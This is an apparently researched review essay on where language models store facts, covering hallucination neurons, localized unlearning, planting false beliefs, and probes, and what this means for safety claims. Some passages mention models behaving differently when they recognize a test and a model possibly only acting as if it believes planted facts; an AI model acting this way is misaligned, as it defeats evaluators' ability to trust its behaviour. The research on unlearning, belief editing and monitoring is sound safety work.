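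The detection finding replicated. Classifiers that used two to nine of a model's 348,160 MLP neurons scored between 0.612 and 0.974, and they did best on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues write that their results exceed the original ones, but they compare a ranking score with what they describe as an accuracy gap. They also left out questions that a model sometimes got right, which makes the task easier.

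The classifiers also did better than chance in all six transfers between Gemma's three question sets. This is consistent with Vaddi and Vaddi, because all three sets ask for short open answers. Together, the two papers suggest the signal carries over to new questions of the same type but not to other tasks.

The evidence that the neurons cause hallucination is much weaker than the paper claims. Switching off nine of them lowered Gemma's accuracy on general questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, but switching off neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. Cavus and colleagues count the drop as confirmation because it is statistically significant. Doubling the neurons' strength also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%, and changing random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%. The pattern looks more like mild general disruption than control over hallucination.

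The paper is most useful for its checks on whether the selected neurons are special. When two neurons almost always fire together, a classifier can use either one, and the penalty for using many neurons makes it keep one more or less arbitrarily. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that was not selected. When the researchers resampled the training data, the overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons.

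Some neurons did recur. The sets for general and biomedical questions in Gemma shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, and one neuron in layer 16 turned up across both datasets and models. A few neurons can therefore pick up a real signal, but many other selections of neurons could probably pick it up too. A list of "hallucination neurons" is one possible summary of that signal and doesn't show where in the model it is located.

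### Neurons that a model needs for everything

A drop in accuracy after suppression can also mean that the neurons matter for everything the model does. A 2025 study of 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters found that masking a handful of neurons was enough to make a model stop working. If a set chosen for a particular fact includes one of these neurons, switching off the set will make the model less likely to answer correctly about that fact and every other fact.

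Comparing the set with random neurons is a poor safeguard. If, hypothetically, ten of Gemma's 348,160 neurons were critical, a random set of nine would include one of them only about once in 4,000 tries. Selecting neurons for their large effects would be far more likely to pick them. Checking several wordings wouldn't remove them either, because they would matter for every wording.

Every suppression study needs to test the same suppression on unrelated facts and ordinary text, and report how much the model's performance on them drops. Dai and colleagues did something close to this in BERT. They took the 20 neurons that appeared most often for a relation, set their output weights to zero, and measured perplexity on that relation and on the other relations.

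| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Rise for this relation | Rise for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 107% | 1% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 37% | 4% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 128% | 4% |
| Work location | 58 | 141% | 10% |

The damage was mostly limited to the targeted facts, so BERT's knowledge neurons are unlikely to be ones that the whole model depends on. The results for citizenship and work location are better evidence of this than those for birthplace and occupation, which BERT was already very unsure about. Facts with different relations also shared almost no neurons (0.09 on average), whereas neurons that the whole model depends on should appear in the sets for many facts.

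The same control can change the conclusion drawn from Chen and colleagues' erasures in LLaMA3-8B. Erasing the neurons for every wording of a fact raised success on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.40, but it also doubled perplexity on ordinary text and badly degraded unrelated answers. Much of that success may therefore have come from damaging the model rather than from finding the whole fact.

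## What the record means for safety claims about a model's insides

Erasing the neurons found for one wording of a fact often leaves the other wordings intact, and erasing more neurons can damage the whole model. This matters a lot if a developer wants to assure the public that a model no longer contains knowledge of how to make a weapon, though it matters little for a fact like the capital of Ireland. At least three kinds of safety claim depend on where a model stores information.

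One safety claim is that training has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers might achieve this in one model by changing certain layers. The claim carries over to a deployed model only if the corresponding layers supply the knowledge there too and the model has no other usable copy.

Another safety claim is that an edit has changed what a model believes. Safety researchers want to change a model's beliefs because it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives the example of making a model believe that it is not in an evaluation. For the claim to hold, the deployed model has to use the new belief in related tasks and keep it when someone disputes it. If the editing method works at a chosen site, that site also has to suit the deployed model.

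Developers may also claim that monitoring a component reveals a behaviour, such as outputting a statement that the model represents as false. This claim holds only if the deployed model has a matching component that responds to the behaviour itself, rather than to the kind of question used in the study, and still does so after further training.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Localized unlearning changes only the weights that seem to hold the knowledge being removed.

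In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues tested whether it matters which weights are edited in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Some edits changed the components with the largest effect on the model's answer, found by causal tracing or a faster approximation of it. Others changed the MLP layers that seem to look up the fact.

To find the lookup layers, the researchers used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. They trained small classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. For CounterFact, they worked backwards from the output because the answers don't fall into a few categories. They identified the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

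They then fine-tuned the chosen components so that the model would name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, keeping the number of trainable weights equal in most versions. Edits at the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than edits to the other sets of components, by more than 40%.

In the relearning test, which was harder, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport reveals little about another's, so a large recovery suggests that the old knowledge survived the edit. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits at traced components, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup layers. Before retraining, classifiers could still identify the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at traced components.

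The relearning result depends on this one task. On CounterFact, hardly any knowledge came back, whichever components the researchers had edited. When they reassigned every player of one sport to golf in the models, relearning was too easy because a few examples were enough to infer the rest. The published figures also average over the three models, so they don't show whether the advantage held in each one.

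The lookup layers add facts about the subject to the subject's hidden state, which is much the same role that Meng and colleagues gave the early site. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the 2022 account of recall. It is evidence against choosing components by their effect on the answer, because that method tended here to select parts that turn a recalled fact into output.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion. They tried to make two models forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. With each of three existing methods, they picked the 10% of MLP neurons most relevant to those facts and changed only those neurons' output weights. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons.

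The main score measures how much a model retains at each level of forgetting. Memory strength is the fraction of an answer the model can complete after seeing the beginning, so a model that needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.8. Mixing each unlearned model's weights with those of the original in steps gradually weakens the unlearning, which gives a curve of forgetting against retention. The main score is the area under that curve, and a larger area is better.

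| How the neurons were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random neurons did best in both models, although WAGLE was very slightly ahead in two follow-up tests. The three methods might have picked the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues planted the facts in a known place. They first trained each model on the authors it should remember, using all its weights. They then taught it the remaining authors by changing only the output weights of a random 10% of neurons. Finally, they tried to remove those authors by changing either the same neurons or a different 10%.

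Knowing the right neurons made no significant difference with any of four unlearning methods (every p-value was above 0.3). With one method, Llama scored 0.619 when the researchers changed the right neurons and 0.625 when they changed the others. They also trained the models to reproduce the MLP outputs of a version that had never learned the facts, and changing the wrong neurons achieved this about as well as changing the right ones.

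These results resemble those of Wang and Veitch, who steered truthfulness equally well from many random heads. But the scores measure what a model can produce right after unlearning, not whether the facts return when someone retrains it.

### Why the two unlearning results conflict

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then tried to recover them. The facts were personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on text about each group could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, chosen separately for that group. The researchers then used unlearning methods to try to remove three groups' details while keeping those of the other three.

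They scored how precisely each method targeted the planted weights. The score is the probability that a random planted weight shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a simple method given the weights to change scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO made the model forget almost as well as the simple method did.

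The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's details and then prompted them 200 times for each forgotten detail. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose their own sites, leaked many.

Changing many different sets of weights can stop a model from giving an answer, but fewer of those changes may prevent the answer from returning. This could reconcile much of the evidence. Changing Lee and colleagues' right neurons or their wrong ones could look equally effective at first, yet give different results after retraining. Running the relearning test on both versions would show whether it does.

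The measure can't explain every result, though. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the informed method did. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the lookup layers already had an advantage on multiple-choice questions before any retraining.

"The right place" also means something different in each study. Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of neurons, neither of which had a special role in recall, while Guo and colleagues compared components with different roles. Intervening in the layers where the model first looks up a fact may help, even if the choice of neurons within those layers matters little.

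The informed method in *LACUNA* also had the advantage that the details to keep were in different weights from the details to remove, so it could change the planted weights fairly freely. In Lee and colleagues' models, the neurons that held the unwanted facts had also taken part in learning the wanted ones, and real models are probably more like this. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which over half of the interventions that reproduced memorized text relied only on components for general language modelling.

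For a safety claim, the relearning test matters more than which site is named. *LACUNA* gives a small example of how developers can assume a site without checking it. Its AlphaEdit runs targeted early-to-middle layers based on earlier work, without a new causal trace. A new trace might not have helped, because the planted weights were scattered across the network, but nobody would know that about a deployed model.

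Testing the deployed model's behaviour is not enough either if the tests cover only ordinary questions. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, argue for checking the parameters as well. That requires knowing which parameters to check, and two localization methods that agree on a site may share the same error. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that the developer would know its location in advance.

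### Changing beliefs

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of planting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The 24 facts ranged from plausible news events to claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

They described each fact in several paragraphs, with background and consequences, and used this description in all three methods:

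- For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- For weight editing, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the model with AlphaEdit.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

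One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model would use it, the researchers asked for smart-oven code and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticize a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Prompting made models use the facts in related tasks, but the models often abandoned those facts under pressure. Training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that models both used in related tasks and kept under pressure, except for some of the most implausible facts.

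This agrees with earlier evidence that edited models generalize new facts poorly, for instance to negated sentences, and extends it to a model more than three times as large as GPT-NeoX. But it isn't a clean test of whether locate-then-edit methods work at 70 billion parameters. AlphaEdit changes the object linked to a subject, and many of the claims had long subjects and objects that didn't fit this format. According to the paper, the editor also changed the first MLP matrix, whereas AlphaEdit normally changes the second. This is probably an error in the description, but editing the wrong matrix could have contributed to the poor results.

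The researchers generated many rewrites of each claim to help the editing method, but adding more did not consistently improve the results. The small size of the edits is also unlikely to be the main problem. When Slocum and colleagues limited fine-tuning on synthetic documents to rank-one changes, it still planted strong beliefs if they trained for ten passes instead of one.

The variety of the training text seems to matter more. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, simple paraphrases of the description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but the varied ones did much better when the model had to use the fact elsewhere. ROME and its successors optimize an edit on a few short prompts, which may be why their edits remain shallow wherever in the model they make them.

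Using synthetic documents also avoids having to find the right layer. Slocum and colleagues tried the method on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and belief in the facts was generally at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. No locate-then-edit method for changing beliefs has evidence this good that it transfers across models.

This training is less precise. Models trained this way tend to bring up the planted subject in unrelated conversations, though the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document reduce this. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests on Qwen3-8B, models trained to believe a single false fact also lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. Their scores on three standard tests, including MMLU, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage.

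### Watching what happens inside

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to separate true from false statements using activations at layer 35, then applied it to the planted facts. For most of these facts, whether planted by prompting or by synthetic documents, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

For prompted facts, this conflicts with the behavioural tests, in which the same models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A probe reading of "true" therefore doesn't guarantee a firm belief. The probe may detect which answer the model will treat as true in the current conversation, which a persuasive prompt can change.

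A stricter probe gave a different result. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to find any direction that separated false statements from true ones, even on topics left out of the probes' training. These probes caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

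Even a successful separation doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact. When researchers examined one such probe, they found that it responded partly to how ordinary a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web text, so the probe may have been detecting this difference in style. Hallucination neurons raise a similar problem, since neurons that predict errors on one kind of task may not predict them on another.

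Sutradhar and Roger, from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, recently used internal evidence to judge a safety tool. They trained one model to believe whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt, so that testers wouldn't need to train a new model for every belief. The training documents covered thousands of false facts, with the relevant tagged fact placed before each document, and the model was tested on facts it had not seen. On simple questions, it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model.

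The model might only have learned to answer as if it believed the fact. This concern grew when the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for using the fact without mentioning the tag. The reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief, so a high score was now, by itself, only weak evidence of belief. They then looked for internal signs of disbelief.

The researchers used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, it estimates how the hidden state there affects the final hidden state and converts the result into likely words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers while the model answered. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but in the trained model they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones.

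Sutradhar and Roger say the readings suggest that the model doesn't internally treat the tagged fact as false, so its behaviour might show what it would do if the fact were true. They tested versions of Qwen3-8B trained for research, and they do not claim that the result holds for a deployed product.

The researchers also fitted the lens to the original Qwen3-8B and then applied it to the fine-tuned versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* gives some support for doing this, since further training largely preserved the base model's representations. But training also added new representations, which a lens fitted to the base model could miss. If a fine-tuned model had started to represent "false, but I should go along with it" in a new way, the count of falsity words could fall without any change in belief.

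One control makes a complete failure of the lens less likely. Models trained on synthetic documents about one false fact still gave a high reading for other false facts, so the lens still worked in those models. The evidence is weaker for the model trained with tags, because its reading was also lower than the original's for false statements outside the tag, though not as close to zero. Either the model had become less sceptical in general or the lens had become less sensitive to its scepticism. Fitting a new lens to the trained model would help show which.

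### Does a safety claim need findings that transfer?

Findings about location would be easier to use in safety work if those from one model predicted where to look in the next. Trott found that this can fail even for closely related models. Among versions of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random starting point, the heads that attend most strongly to the previous token were in layer 3 for some and layer 4 for others.

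Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, a pattern someone could use to predict what will happen in another model. However, the study measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. Trott considers a shared function probably the only strict requirement for calling two mechanisms the same, and treats position and timing as further evidence.

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to follow models through training, and to vary the data and starting points, in order to explain why a mechanism forms. They report that broad mechanisms tend to recur across checkpoints and model sizes, while the particular components involved change. A description such as "neuron 347 in layer 8" may therefore be too specific to remain true after more training, even for the same model. They aim to predict a property before training ends, then to intervene during training,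 and eventually to design training that reliably produces the property.

One could reasonably reply that a safety case doesn't need findings that replicate across models. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. If developers show that a monitor works in the model they are about to deploy, it doesn't matter whether the same monitor would work in Qwen or GPT-2 XL. Trott discusses two forms of this objection. One is that interpretability can be the study of single cases, and the other is that automated tools could repeat the search on every new model. Trott answers that researchers seem to want general findings, and that a theory would still help them describe how models differ.

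Those answers defend generalization as a scientific goal, but they don't show that a safety case needs it. Biderman and colleagues themselves accept that explaining a single finished model can be useful for product assurance. The reply is right on this point, because a developer can run a relearning attack on the deployed model, challenge its planted beliefs or test a probe on its outputs. Good results on those tests are stronger evidence for the safety case than finding facts stored at the same site in ten other models.

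Even with the reply, this work has to be repeated for each new model. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020, in a passage Trott quotes, that without universality researchers would have to study a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year", and models have kept changing since. An automated search makes repetition less work, but it will return a best layer for any model, even one for which the search's noise level or window is unsuitable. Someone still has to check the result against random sites and measure the damage to unrelated abilities.

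Validation itself also still depends partly on other models. Nobody knows where a deployed model stores its knowledge, so researchers can measure a localization method's accuracy only in models like those in *LACUNA*, where they planted the facts. Similarly, a developer testing a monitor for a rare behaviour needs confirmed examples, and the deployed model may produce few or none. Researchers can train a copy to show the behaviour, but success on the copy supports the monitor in the deployed model only if the behaviour would look the same inside both.
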